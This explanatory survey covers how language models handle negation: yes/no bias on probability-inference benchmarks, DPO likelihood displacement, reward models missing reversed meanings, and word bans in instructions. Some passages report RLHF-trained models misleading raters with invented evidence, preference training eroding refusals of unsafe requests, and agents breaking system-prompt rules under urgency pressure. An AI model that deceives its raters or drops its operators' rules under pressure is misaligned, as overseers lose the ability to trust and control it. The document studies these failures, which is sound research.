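Newer models also do better with a negative prefix than with "not" in some questions. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models on 14,320 short prompts about what follows from words such as "probably", "might" and "must". For example, "Savir must be at the party" implies that Savir is probably at the party, but "Savir might be at the party" does not. The prompts use thirteen patterns of inference, ten of which are valid.

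Each prompt asks about a conclusion in either an affirmative form ("Is it true that...?") or a negated form ("Is it false that...?"), and negating the question swaps the right answer. The researchers turned off step-by-step reasoning wherever a model allowed it and scored only the first word of the answer, so the results apply to immediate replies. This may put the DeepSeek-R1 models at a particular disadvantage, because they were built to reason before answering.

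Many models favoured "Yes" or "No" whatever the question. Ordinary accuracy can hide this, so Hasan and colleagues calculated a competence floor. They averaged a model's accuracy over the two kinds of question whose right answer is "Yes", did the same for "No", and took the lower figure:

floor = min(accuracy when "Yes" is right, accuracy when "No" is right).

| | Right answer | Always says "Yes" | Qwen3 0.6B | Gemma 4 31B |
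|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid inference, affirmative question | Yes | 100% | 99.7% | 97.7% |
| Invalid inference, negated question | Yes | 100% | 87.8% | 37.2% |
| Valid inference, negated question | No | 0% | 16.0% | 76.1% |
| Invalid inference, affirmative question | No | 0% | 3.0% | 98.0% |
| Average when "Yes" is right | | 100% | 93.8% | 67.5% |
| Average when "No" is right | | 0% | 9.5% | 87.1% |
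| **Competence floor** | | **0%** | **9.5%** | **67.5%** |

A model that always says "Yes" would get about half the questions right, because about half are negated, but its floor would be zero. Qwen3 0.6B comes close to this, with an overall accuracy of 54.8% and a floor of 9.5%. Random guessing would give a floor of 50%, and only nine of the 29 models beat that. Gemma 4 31B had the highest floor, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 64.2%. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 57.0%.

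A model can score below 50% on questions with one of the two answers without merely guessing. GPT-5.4-mini was right on 45.5% of questions when the answer was "Yes" and 79.9% when it was "No", an average of about 63%. It can clearly tell many of the cases apart but leans towards "No".

The direction of the bias varied between models. In the Qwen3 family, the bias was strongest in the smallest model and weakest in the largest. People tend to agree with survey questions regardless of their content, but a 2025 study by Braun, which Hasan and colleagues cite, found that language models leaned towards "No" in English.

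Negation has a large effect on some of the best models, but it isn't the main cause of this bias across the whole group. Counting only affirmative questions raises the floor from 67.5% to 97.7% for Gemma 4 31B and from 57.0% to 87.0% for Opus 4.7, but even then only ten models have a floor above 50%.

### "Is it not correct that...?"

Accuracy depended heavily on how a question expressed negation. Hasan and colleagues compared questions beginning "Is it incorrect that...?" or "Is it invalid to conclude that...?" with otherwise identical ones beginning "Is it not correct that...?" or "Is it not valid to conclude that...?" Average accuracy was 52.3% with the negative prefix and 33.6% with "not". Changing the activity in the prompt, for example from a party to a meeting, typically changed a model's accuracy by only 3 or 4 points.

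These scores assume that both versions have the same right answer, but in English they often don't. Someone who asks "Is it not correct that Savir might be there?" usually expects the reply "Yes" to mean that it is correct, though taken literally it means that it is not correct. The researchers acknowledge this ambiguity and used the prefix questions as a clearer comparison, but they didn't have people answer the questions, so they have no measure of how often English speakers would choose each reading.

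Their figures do allow a rough check. With only two possible answers, any answer that is wrong on the literal reading is right on the conventional one. The models below almost always gave a clear "Yes" or "No" in the main test, so subtracting the literal score from 100% gives a good estimate of their score on the conventional reading.

| Model | "Incorrect" or "invalid" | "Not correct" or "not valid", literal reading | Same answers, conventional reading |
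|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 77.6% | 13.7% | 86.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 17.5% | 82.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 78.1% | 20.8% | 79.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 66.6% | 26.3% | 73.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.2% | 29.8% | 70.2% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 91.5% | 37.2% | 62.8% |
| GPT-oss 120B | 69.5% | 44.6% | 55.4% |

On the conventional reading, the first five models do at least as well with "not" as with a prefix. Eleven of the fifteen question templates use a valid inference, so a model that always said "Yes" would score about 27% on the literal reading. The first three models scored well below that, which a general tendency to agree can't explain. They must have worked out which inferences were valid and then answered as if the question were "Is it correct that...?" For these models, the conventional reading could explain the entire gap.

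The ambiguity doesn't explain all the results. GPT-oss 120B and Gemma 4 31B followed neither reading consistently, and models treated similar phrases differently. Average accuracy was only 29.2% on "Does it not follow that...?", which has the same ambiguity. "Is it not probable that...?" can also invite agreement, but accuracy on it was 56.5%, about the same as on "Is it incorrect that...?" Perhaps models read "not probable" as a unit meaning "improbable", whereas "Is it not correct that...?" is a stock way of seeking agreement.

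Unambiguous negation also lowered the scores. Average accuracy fell from 71.0% for "Is it true that...?" to 58.4% for "Is it false that...?" Part of this drop may come from a flaw in the answer key. Suppose a model is told that Savir might be at the party and is then asked, "Is it false that it is probable that Savir will be at the party?" The answer in the key is "Yes", but the prompt doesn't specify how likely Savir is to come, so a reader could reasonably say "No". Asking whether it is invalid to conclude that Savir will probably be there avoids this problem. Gemma 4 31B answered nearly every question correctly with the wording "valid" or "invalid", compared with 85% for "true" or "false".

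Valid inferences don't have this flaw, so they give a fairer picture of the remaining errors. One of the five negated forms in the main test is the ambiguous "Does it not follow that...?", so a model that always read it the conventional way could score at most about 80% on negated questions about valid inferences. Gemma 4 31B and Opus 4.7 both scored about 76%, close to that limit, so they seem to have made few real errors with negation here. Part of Opus's score may come from a tendency to answer "No", which is the right answer to all of these questions. Sonnet 4.6 got 99.4% of the affirmative versions right but only 63.6% of the negated ones, so it probably missed some unambiguous negations.

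Many of the smaller models were unreliable however the question was worded, mostly because they favoured one answer. Even with the stronger models, a one-word answer to a negative question can be ambiguous. If someone asks "Is it not safe to take these together?" and the model replies only "Yes", the user may think the combination is safe when the answer was that it is not. A reply that states the conclusion, such as "No, they are not safe together", avoids this problem, but a test that scores only the first word can't measure how often models reply this way.

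## What preference training repairs, hides or reverses

When comparing answers to a negative question, a rater will probably prefer "No, they are not safe together" to a bare "Yes" because it is harder to misunderstand. Preference training can therefore make such answers clearer. Whether it also makes them more accurate depends on which differences between responses it rewards and whether raters notice a reversed meaning.

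### What the training formulas reward

Most reward models use the Bradley–Terry formula, which converts two scores into the probability that one option beats the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from this formula:

probability that a rater prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂ = σ(*r*(*x*, *y*₁) − *r*(*x*, *y*₂)).

Here *x* is the prompt, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are two responses, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the score for a response. The logistic function, σ(*t*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*t*)), turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives 88%. To train the reward model, developers take each recorded choice, with chosen response *y*⁺ and rejected response *y*⁻, and minimise

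reward-model loss = −log σ(*r*(*x*, *y*⁺) − *r*(*x*, *y*⁻)).

In RLHF, they then train the language model to earn high scores, with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the instruction-tuned version it started from. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best solution to this problem has a simple property:

*r*(*x*, *y*) = β log [π(*y* | *x*) / π_ref(*y* | *x*)] + a term that depends only on the prompt.

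In this formula, π(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, π_ref(*y* | *x*) is the probability under the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so the last term cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the rest into the reward-model loss gives a loss that needs no reward model:

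DPO loss = −log σ(β log [π(*y*⁺ | *x*) / π_ref(*y*⁺ | *x*)] − β log [π(*y*⁻ | *x*) / π_ref(*y*⁻ | *x*)]).

Both losses depend only on a margin between two whole responses. Neither has a separate term for truth or polarity, so a model can learn polarity from a pair only if the two responses differ in polarity and the label reflects that difference.

In the preference pair "It is not safe to take both" and "It is safe to take both", the shared opening "It is" cancels out of the DPO margin because a model's log-probability for a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. Training then acts on the choice between "not" and "safe" and on the words after it, which directly teaches the model polarity. If both responses call the combination unsafe and one is better organised, the model mostly learns organisation from the pair.

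Raters also make mistakes. Suppose they compare pairs in which one response has the right polarity and the other has reversed it. They notice the reversal in a share *q* of the pairs. In the rest they choose on style, which favours the reversed response in a share *s* of cases. Then

share of labels that favour the right response = *q* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *s*).

Missed reversals weaken the training signal, but they reverse it only when the reversed response tends to be the more polished one. If style is unrelated to correctness, *s* is 50%, and more than half the labels are correct as long as raters notice some of the reversals. If *s* is 70%, raters who notice 40% of reversals label 58% of the pairs correctly, but raters who notice only 20% label 44% correctly, which would train a reward model to score the error higher.

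### How preferring "No" can promote "Yes"

DPO can also go wrong even when every label is correct, because the margin between two responses can grow while both become less probable. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses each start with a probability of 10%, and training cuts the first to 1% and the second to 0.01%. The chosen response is now 100 times as probable as the rejected one, and with β at 0.1 the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.49. But the model is a tenth as likely to produce the chosen response as before, and about 19 percentage points of probability have moved to responses that nobody rated.

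In likelihood displacement, the probability of the chosen response falls during preference training. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) points out that training can keep lowering the loss by pushing the rejected response's probability towards zero, whatever happens to the chosen one's. The logarithm in the loss adds to this tendency, because cutting the rejected response's probability from 0.2% to 0.1% changes the margin as much as raising the chosen response's from 40% to 80%.

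In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) explain where the lost probability goes. A model computes a final vector for the current position, which they call the hidden embedding. Each token in the vocabulary has its own output vector. The model scores each token by multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding the results, then converts the scores into probabilities.

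Imagine a model with only three possible answers and two-dimensional output vectors:

- "No" = (−1, 1)
- "Never" = (−1.5, 1)
- "Yes" = (1, 1)

The first coordinate roughly represents polarity, and "Never" is a more emphatic "No". To raise the probability of "No" relative to "Never", training moves the final vector in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (0.5, 0). The table starts from a final vector of (0, 1), where the three answers are equally probable, and keeps the output vectors fixed.

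| Steps of (0.5, 0) | Final vector | Score for "No" | Score for "Never" | Score for "Yes" | Probability of "No" | Probability of "Never" | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 1 | (0.5, 1) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.5 | 22.2% | 17.3% | 60.4% |
| 2 | (1, 1) | 0 | −0.5 | 2 | 11.1% | 6.7% | 82.1% |
| 4 | (2, 1) | −1 | −2 | 3 | 1.8% | 0.7% | 97.6% |

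Each step widens the gap between "No" and "Never" by 0.25, as the loss requires. But "Never" lies further out than "No" on the same side, so moving away from "Never" means moving towards "Yes". After four steps, "No" is 2.7 times as probable as "Never", but the model almost always answers "Yes".

A pair with opposite polarities behaves differently. If raters prefer "No" to "Yes", the direction is (−2, 0), and one step of that size changes the probabilities to 27% for "No", 73% for "Never" and 0.5% for "Yes". "No" still loses probability, but to "Never", which has a similar meaning. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse, for example because they mean the opposite.

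Their mathematical analysis generalises the example. For single-token responses, the preferred token loses more probability when its output vector is similar to the rejected token's, and when the output vectors of other probable tokens align with the difference between those two vectors. Those other tokens gain the most probability.

Razin and colleagues tested this in real models with prompts that contain a statement and ask the model to say in one word whether it agrees. They first trained each model to give the preferred word, then ran DPO on a single prompt. The table gives the largest fall during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

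| Model | Preferred | Rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes, yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | yes, Yeah, no |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | sure, Maybe, No, Never |
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 → 0.27 | yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.77 | yes |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 → 0.03 | yes |

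When the two words in a pair had similar meanings, words of the opposite polarity were among those that gained the most probability. When the pair was "Yes" and "No", the notable gains went to other spellings of "Yes", such as a lower-case version or one with a space in front, so the steepest fall in the table, from 0.99 to 0.03, was harmless. In most of the other runs, too, some of the lost probability went to a variant of the preferred word.

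The results show that preference training can reverse a model's answer even when the labels are correct and the loss is falling. Results were similar for base models that had skipped the first training step, and for IPO, another method that trains directly on preference pairs. But these experiments trained models on one prompt with one-word answers, which is far from normal practice. They also measured the polarity of the model's answer, not how the model reads a "not" in the question.

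### Similar pairs and the loss of refusals

Longer responses bring in a second kind of similarity. As a model works through a response, it produces a final vector at each token. Let *S*⁺ be the sum of these vectors for the preferred response and *S*⁻ the sum for the rejected one. Razin and colleagues define the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

CHES = *S*⁺ · *S*⁻ − *S*⁺ · *S*⁺,

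where the dot means multiplying matching coordinates and adding the results. If *S*⁺ is (3, 1), a rejected response with *S*⁻ = (4, 2) scores 14 − 10 = 4, while one with *S*⁻ = (1, −2) scores 1 − 10 = −9. A high score means that, to the model, the two responses look much alike.

The researchers ranked the pairs in two public preference datasets by this score, took groups of 512 from different points in the ranking, and trained a separate model on each group. In the main results, the preferred responses' probability always fell more in groups with higher scores. In the lowest-scoring groups, it rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict displacement, although earlier work had suggested it would.

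They then trained chat models to refuse unsafe requests, a more realistic task. For each request, the model wrote two responses, and another model judged whether each one was a refusal. A refusal was preferred to a non-refusal, and a reward model settled ties. Because the chat models already refused most requests, both responses were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs.

DPO made the models refuse less often, although nothing in the labels rewarded compliance over refusal. On the training requests, the refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. It fell by similar amounts on requests left out of training. As in the "No" and "Never" example, training on pairs of similar refusals moved probability towards the opposite behaviour.

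When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest CHES scores, refusal rates rose instead of falling. They adjusted the scores for length because longer rejected responses tend to score higher. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but beyond that refusal rates fell again. Adding an ordinary next-token loss on the preferred response also prevented the fall, though it raised refusals by less. Pairs of two refusals or two non-refusals tended to score higher than mixed pairs, which fits the explanation. The drawback of filtering is that it discards at least 85% of the data.

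This could be a problem for pairs that differ by a single "not", which isolate polarity better than any other kind but might have similar vectors because of their shared wording. It is reassuring that when "Yes" was paired with "No", the lost probability went to answers with the correct polarity. It is unclear whether this holds for full sentences that differ only in a negation, which Razin and colleagues did not test.

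### How common displacement is, and what reduces it

Later work suggests that displacement follows from the DPO loss itself, not just from badly chosen pairs. In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) showed that the same loss also solves a second, less sensible problem, where the penalty for moving away from the reference model covers only the responses in the dataset. Under a mild assumption, the best solution to that problem cuts the probability of every response in the dataset, chosen or rejected, to at most 37% of its original value.

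They also tracked individual responses while training Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts. Of the chosen responses that became less probable during the first pass through the data, 99.63% became even less probable in each of the next three passes. This figure measures how persistent displacement was once it had begun, but not how often the lost probability went to a response with the opposite meaning.

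Their remedy, SquaredPO, changes the loss to make the penalty on a response stronger as its probability falls. Only 4.21% of the chosen responses that fell in the first pass then kept falling. GPT-4 compared the resulting summaries with those of the original model:

| Passes through the data | DPO preferred to the original | SquaredPO preferred to the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
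| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the decline that came with longer training, but a developer who stopped after one pass would have seen little benefit. Chosen responses still lost probability on average, though less than they did without SquaredPO.

Another remedy, *DPO-Shift* (2025), raises the probability of the chosen response but narrows its margin over the rejected one. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) studies a loss with an added term that anchors the chosen response's probability, similar to the one Razin and colleagues compared with filtering. It also describes a "squeezing effect" that Ren and Sutherland identified, in which lowering the probability of rejected responses concentrates probability on whichever token was already the most probable. If that token reverses the meaning, this effect would make the reversal more probable.

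Better control of displacement doesn't necessarily produce a more capable model. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model five times with each of 20 DPO variants, and no variant produced a significantly more accurate model than plain DPO. That comparison measured accuracy, so it could have missed a change in how often a model reversed its answers.

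The harm from displacement also depends on the task. According to *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), several studies found that DPO tends to make models worse at mathematics and reasoning, where few responses are correct and probability lost from one correct response has few others to move to. For an ordinary question about safety, probability could shift among "No", "It isn't safe" and "Avoid taking both" without harm, because all three have the right polarity.

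### Can reward models detect a reversal?

If a reversal of meaning barely changes a reward model's score, it will have little effect on RLHF. Several tests show that reward models can overlook small changes in meaning, although the text-based tests did not isolate negation.

Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, built pairs of similar prompts that need different answers. One pair asks for the primary colours in the subtractive colour model (cyan, magenta and yellow) and in the additive model (red, green and blue). A reward model should score each answer higher with its own prompt than with the other. Reward models based on LLaMA-7B matched a prompt to the right answer 53.6% of the time and an answer to the right prompt 49.4% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and people scored about 82% on both tasks.

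Most of the pairs were not opposites, although the colour example works like an antonym test. The researchers selected the pairs by the similarity of their sentence vectors, and many came from translation, summarisation and paraphrasing. The human figure is also rough, because it comes from the researchers' own majority votes on 100 items. The failure is still relevant to negation, because a reward model that can't match answers to similar prompts would also have trouble rewarding different answers to "Which of these is safe?" and "Which of these is not safe?"

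*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) changed the response instead of the prompt. In one example, a reward model gave 4.48 points to a correct answer that describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the answer wrong but lowered the score only to 4.47. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the correct answer has a 50.2% chance of being preferred to this wrong one. A longer version of the wrong answer scored 4.66, which gives it a 54% chance of being preferred to the correct one.

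Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models on correct and incorrect responses in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with formatting. The best model overall, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, preferred the correct response 74.7% of the time when both had the same style. Its accuracy rose to 89.0% when the correct response had the more elaborate style, and fell to 46.6% when the incorrect one did. In that last case, a preference label can favour an error because style outweighs a mistake that the reward model only weakly detects.

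The same model was 95.7% accurate on safety prompts, where it had to tell appropriate replies from inappropriate ones, mostly by whether they refused. Reward models can therefore detect a reversal when it changes the whole response. A single "not" in a long answer is a much smaller signal, closer to the altered word in the Schrödinger example.

Reward models can also be too sensitive to wording. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025), in *reWordBench*, made changes that should not affect which response is better, such as paraphrasing, adding typos or appending "and false is not true" five times. The leading reward models they tested became much less accurate. In one case, swapping the format of mathematical answers cut accuracy from over 95% to 73%.

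Training a reward model to give paraphrases similar scores made it more robust. On the harder chat questions, altering the questions lowered accuracy by an average of 16.6 points before this training and 8.7 points after it. But accuracy on the unaltered questions also fell, from 70.6% to 66.4%, possibly because a model trained to overlook differences in wording also overlooks some that matter. With negation, overlooking differences in wording conflicts with noticing differences in meaning, because "not safe" should score like "unsafe" but not like "safe".

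Reward models could also add a bias by favoring positive words. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) had ten reward models score single tokens as answers to a question about the "greatest thing ever". Positive words scored higher, as they should for that question, but most of the models also distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. If the pattern also held for other questions, the models might score a reassuring answer above a correct warning, but this experiment doesn't establish that.

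The most direct evidence on reward scores and negation comes from images. *NegT2IBench* (2026) tests models that judge whether a generated picture fits a prompt, including prompts that specify what the picture should not contain. It measures how well the models' rankings agree with people's, on a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, 0 is none, and a negative figure means the model tended to rank the pictures in the opposite order from people. For six automatic scores based on text–image similarity or learned rewards, agreement was between 20.5 and 49.1 for prompts with one affirmative requirement, and fell to between −22.2 and 20.7 for prompts with one negated requirement.

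The benchmark also tested instruction-tuned models as judges, a role they often have in preference training. It included an affirmative and a negated question about each requirement, so the correct answer should always change. Qwen3-VL-32B changed its answer for 77.5% of the requirements, while the older and smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B did so for only 40.7%. The two largest judges lost 7.8 and 16.9 points of agreement with people when the questions used negation, so larger judges were not consistently more reliable. These figures are not estimates for text-based reward models, because judging pictures adds difficulties that text doesn't have. They show that scores can match human judgments on affirmative requests and fail on negated ones.

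### How to tell repair from masking

Preference training might also make errors harder to notice without making them rarer. For negation, masking means that people find fewer errors in a model's answers although its results on paired tests have not improved to match. A simple formula shows how this can happen:

visible errors = actual errors × share that raters detect.

Suppose a model misses the negation in 20 of 100 answers and raters detect three-quarters of these errors, or 15. If training makes the answers more persuasive without correcting any of the errors, and raters then detect only 40%, they count 8. The error rate they measure has almost halved, but the model still misses the negation in 20 answers.

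To tell the two apart, researchers would need versions of one model saved immediately before and after preference training. They would measure both the errors that raters find in ordinary answers and the errors on a paired test:

| Errors that raters find | Errors on the paired test | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Fall | Fall by a similar proportion | Repair |
| Fall | Stay about the same | Masking |
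| Fall | Rise | Masking, with new errors |
| Stay the same or rise | Fall | Improvement that raters miss |

A fair paired test using Yoon and colleagues' answer change rate would cover only the plain questions that both versions of the model answer correctly, and would also check whether each new answer is true. Refusals and replies such as "It depends" should be counted separately, since a model could avoid visible errors by giving fewer definite answers.

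With an open model, researchers can also examine probabilities. Accuracy on negated prompts would indicate repair better than sensitivity, which was already near its maximum in the base models that Zhou and colleagues tested. Researchers should also record the probabilities of the correct and reversed answers separately, because the reversed answer can become more likely even as the margin between the chosen and rejected responses grows, as in the "No" and "Never" case.

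### The evidence for masking

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known evidence that RLHF can mislead raters. They trained models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. People had three minutes to judge whether each answer was correct and ten minutes to judge each program.

| Task and source of the reward | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs approved, before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved, after RLHF |
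|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, reward model trained for the task | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, reward model trained on general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | – | 18.3 points higher |

Approval rose while correctness barely changed, which fits the definition of masking. For a fair comparison of approval rates, Wen and colleagues used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. After training, the models defended wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent but untrue arguments. Raters were a weak check even before RLHF, when they approved more than 40% of the wrong answers about stories.

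In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found serious problems in the original paper's training code. It cut off the stories so early that, by their estimate, 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer, and it never gave the reward model the story. The language model therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, and the reward model could score arguments only on how convincing they sounded.

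Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, this time giving both models the full story. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1 and had the model reason in steps. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward no longer increased at the expense of correctness. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full stories.

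The reply considerably weakens the original study as evidence about ordinary RLHF. It doesn't show that the human judgements were wrong, because Chandna and colleagues did not repeat that part of the study. They also reran only one of the three settings, and they accept that training on human approval can create incentives to mislead. Together, the two studies suggest that masking is most likely when neither the model nor the reward model can check the answer.

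Negation errors occur in both kinds of situation. If a user supplies some recipes and asks "Which of these recipes does not contain nuts?", the prompt contains everything needed to check the answer. This resembles the corrected experiment, and a reward model that detects the "not" could reward the right answer. If a user asks whether two drugs are unsafe together, a rater without medical knowledge may have to judge the answer only by its tone and organisation, as in the original experiment. The rater could then prefer a confident answer with the wrong polarity. These are inferences by analogy, since neither study tested negation.

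There is less direct evidence. The comparison of base and finished models by So and colleagues can't distinguish repair from masking, because it covers all of post-training and doesn't measure how many errors raters would have noticed. The experiments by Razin and colleagues do isolate preference training. They show that it can turn "No" into "Yes" or refusal into compliance, but not how often this happens in commercial models.

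## Instructions that say what not to do

A prohibition requires a model to act on a negation, not just answer a question about one. Suppose a shop tells its customer-service model "Do not mention the discount", and the model mentions it anyway. There are at least three possible causes:

- Misreading: the model processed the instruction as if the "not" were missing, or applied it to the wrong thing.
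- Slip: the model processed the instruction as a ban, but the ban was too weak to keep the discount out of the reply.
- Non-compliance: the model processed the instruction as a ban but gave priority to something else, such as a customer's urgent request.

The reply looks the same in all three cases, so telling them apart means changing something and seeing whether the failures stop.

| Failure | Model's answer when asked what the rule forbids | Change that should reduce the failures |
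|---|---|---|
| Misreading | Wrong | State the same rule without a negation |
| Slip | Right | Forbid something the model is less likely to say |
| Non-compliance | Right | Remove the pressure or the competing goal, but keep the wording |

The last column gives the stronger evidence, because a model that explains a rule correctly may still have failed to apply it while writing. Models in earlier tests likewise recognised negations more reliably than they used them.

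If an instruction is no longer in the model's input, the result can look like any of these failures. When a conversation gets long, some systems replace the older text with a summary, which may leave out a minor instruction. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) tests this with 15 such instructions, including "Never include my name in your replies or in any tool call." When a model breaks a rule, it therefore makes sense to check first whether the rule was still in its input.

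*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) provides the clearest evidence of non-compliance. It put 12 models under nine kinds of pressure from a simulated employee. A claim of urgency lowered compliance in eight of the models, even when the system prompt explicitly told them to resist such tactics. The drop depends on how rushed the employee sounds, so misreading is unlikely to explain it.

### Forbidding the obvious answer

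*Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) studied how one small instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, handles a ban on a single word. Rana wrote or collected 2,500 prompts that each have one natural answer, such as "The capital of France is ___" and "Spill the ___". The model had to answer each prompt in exactly one word, first freely and then with an instruction not to use the natural answer.

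Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt under the ban and compared them with the probability of the forbidden word when there was no ban. The first version of the paper, from January 2026, contained several errors, and Rana later reran every experiment. The corrected results are:

| Probability of the word without the ban | Prompts | Answers that used the word despite the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Below 20% | 1,004 | 5.4% |
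| 20% to 40% | 165 | 14.1% |
| 40% to 60% | 146 | 21.4% |
| 60% to 80% | 282 | 21.9% |
| 80% or more | 903 | 43.9% |

A logistic curve fitted to all 40,000 answers summarises the trend:

probability of a violation = σ(−2.95 + 2.76*P*₀),

where *P*₀ is the word's probability without the ban. The formula gives a violation rate of about 5% for a word the model would never have used and 45% for one it was certain to use. Individual prompts vary widely around this curve.

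In many of the failures, the ban seems to have made the banned word less likely, but not by enough. Rana counted a prompt as a failure if the model's single most probable answer broke the ban, which happened for 624 of the 2,500 prompts. Among words with a starting probability of at least 80%, the ban cut the probability by an average of 90 percentage points in the successes but only 19 points in the failures. Part of this gap follows from the definition of failure, since a word whose probability falls by 90 points can't remain the top answer. But the pattern also matches what Yoon and colleagues found for negated questions, where the effect was in the right direction but too weak.

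A forbidden word named in the prompt can act as a cue, as "talk" did for BERT, but this is not the usual cause of failure. The ban made the word more probable in 27% of the failures, lowered its probability by more than 10 points in another 40%, and made little difference in the remaining third. The probability also rose in 13% of the successes. The amount of attention the model gave the forbidden word did not seem to matter either. That word got more attention than "Do not" in 90% of the failures and 93% of the successes.

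The increase was typical of failures with words the model had been unlikely to use. Only 62 of the 1,004 prompts in the lowest group failed, but in those the ban raised the word's probability by an average of 41 percentage points. The ban may have done this by revealing the answer, since Rana kept only prompts for which another language model gave the target word as the best answer. A model that doesn't know the chemical symbol for gold can learn it from an instruction not to write "Au". A test could separate this hint from the effect of mere repetition by mentioning the word without forbidding it.

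A bigger problem with using this task to test prohibitions is that a model told not to answer "Paris" can only give a false or evasive one-word answer about the capital of France. In some of the violations, the model may therefore have favored a correct answer over obeying the ban. Both explanations predict more violations when the model is more certain of the answer, so the trend in the table isn't evidence for one over the other.

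### Prohibitions that leave room for a good answer

In the party game Taboo, a player describes a word without using a list of related words, so a good answer that obeys the ban is always possible. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) gave two open models 194 cards from an Italian edition of the game. Gemma 3 4B avoided the forbidden words in 34.0% of its descriptions when the prompt didn't list them, and in 91.2% when the prompt listed and forbade them, even though the rule also covered other words with the same root.

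Naming forbidden words therefore helped far more than it hurt, even in a model smaller than Rana's. Naming a word may still have made the model more likely to use it on a few cards, but leaving out the list to avoid suggesting those words would have produced much worse results.

The game was also tested on the same model with step-by-step reasoning on and off, a comparison that the main tests of negated questions lack. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b obeyed the rules on 97.4% of the cards with reasoning and 72.2% without it. With neither reasoning nor the list of forbidden words, only 24.7% of its descriptions avoided those words, so the ban had a large effect even on immediate replies. The remaining failures without reasoning look more like slips than a general failure to read the prohibition. With reasoning, the model never used a forbidden word itself and broke the rules only by using related words.

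Larger models do well on a plain word ban too. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, tested 15 models, including GPT-5.5, Claude 4.7 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, with 1 to 12 instructions at a time. A program checked each instruction, so the scores don't depend on another model's judgement. The averages across all 15 models include three kinds of prohibition and one requirement for comparison:

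| Instruction | Success when it was the only instruction | Success across all tests |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid a given word | 98% | 90% |
| Include given words | 98% | 80% |
| Use no digits | 99% | 83% |
| Avoid a given letter | 47% | 51% |

When given only one instruction, models avoided a forbidden word as reliably as they included a required one, and they did so more reliably when there were other instructions too. This doesn't show that prohibitions are easier to follow, because a model can avoid many words by accident. Unlike the Taboo study, this test didn't measure how often that happens.

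Bans on a letter were much harder to follow, probably for reasons that have little to do with negation. Models process tokens rather than letters, and they can break the rule in almost every sentence. Their partial-credit scores were nearly 49 points higher than their rate of full success, which Vasileva takes as evidence that they understand the rule but can't follow it. The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because each banned letter makes up only roughly 2% to 7% of English text. If partial credit measures the share of letters that obey the rule, a text that ignored the ban would still score at least 93%.

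Some of the tests gave models two contradictory instructions. When one instruction banned a letter and the other required a word containing it, models included the word in 73% of cases and never avoided the letter. But when one banned digits and the other required numbers with a certain sum, models obeyed the ban in 91% of cases. So models sometimes follow a prohibition over a competing instruction, and when they don't, it can be because they prioritized the other instruction rather than because they misunderstood the prohibition.

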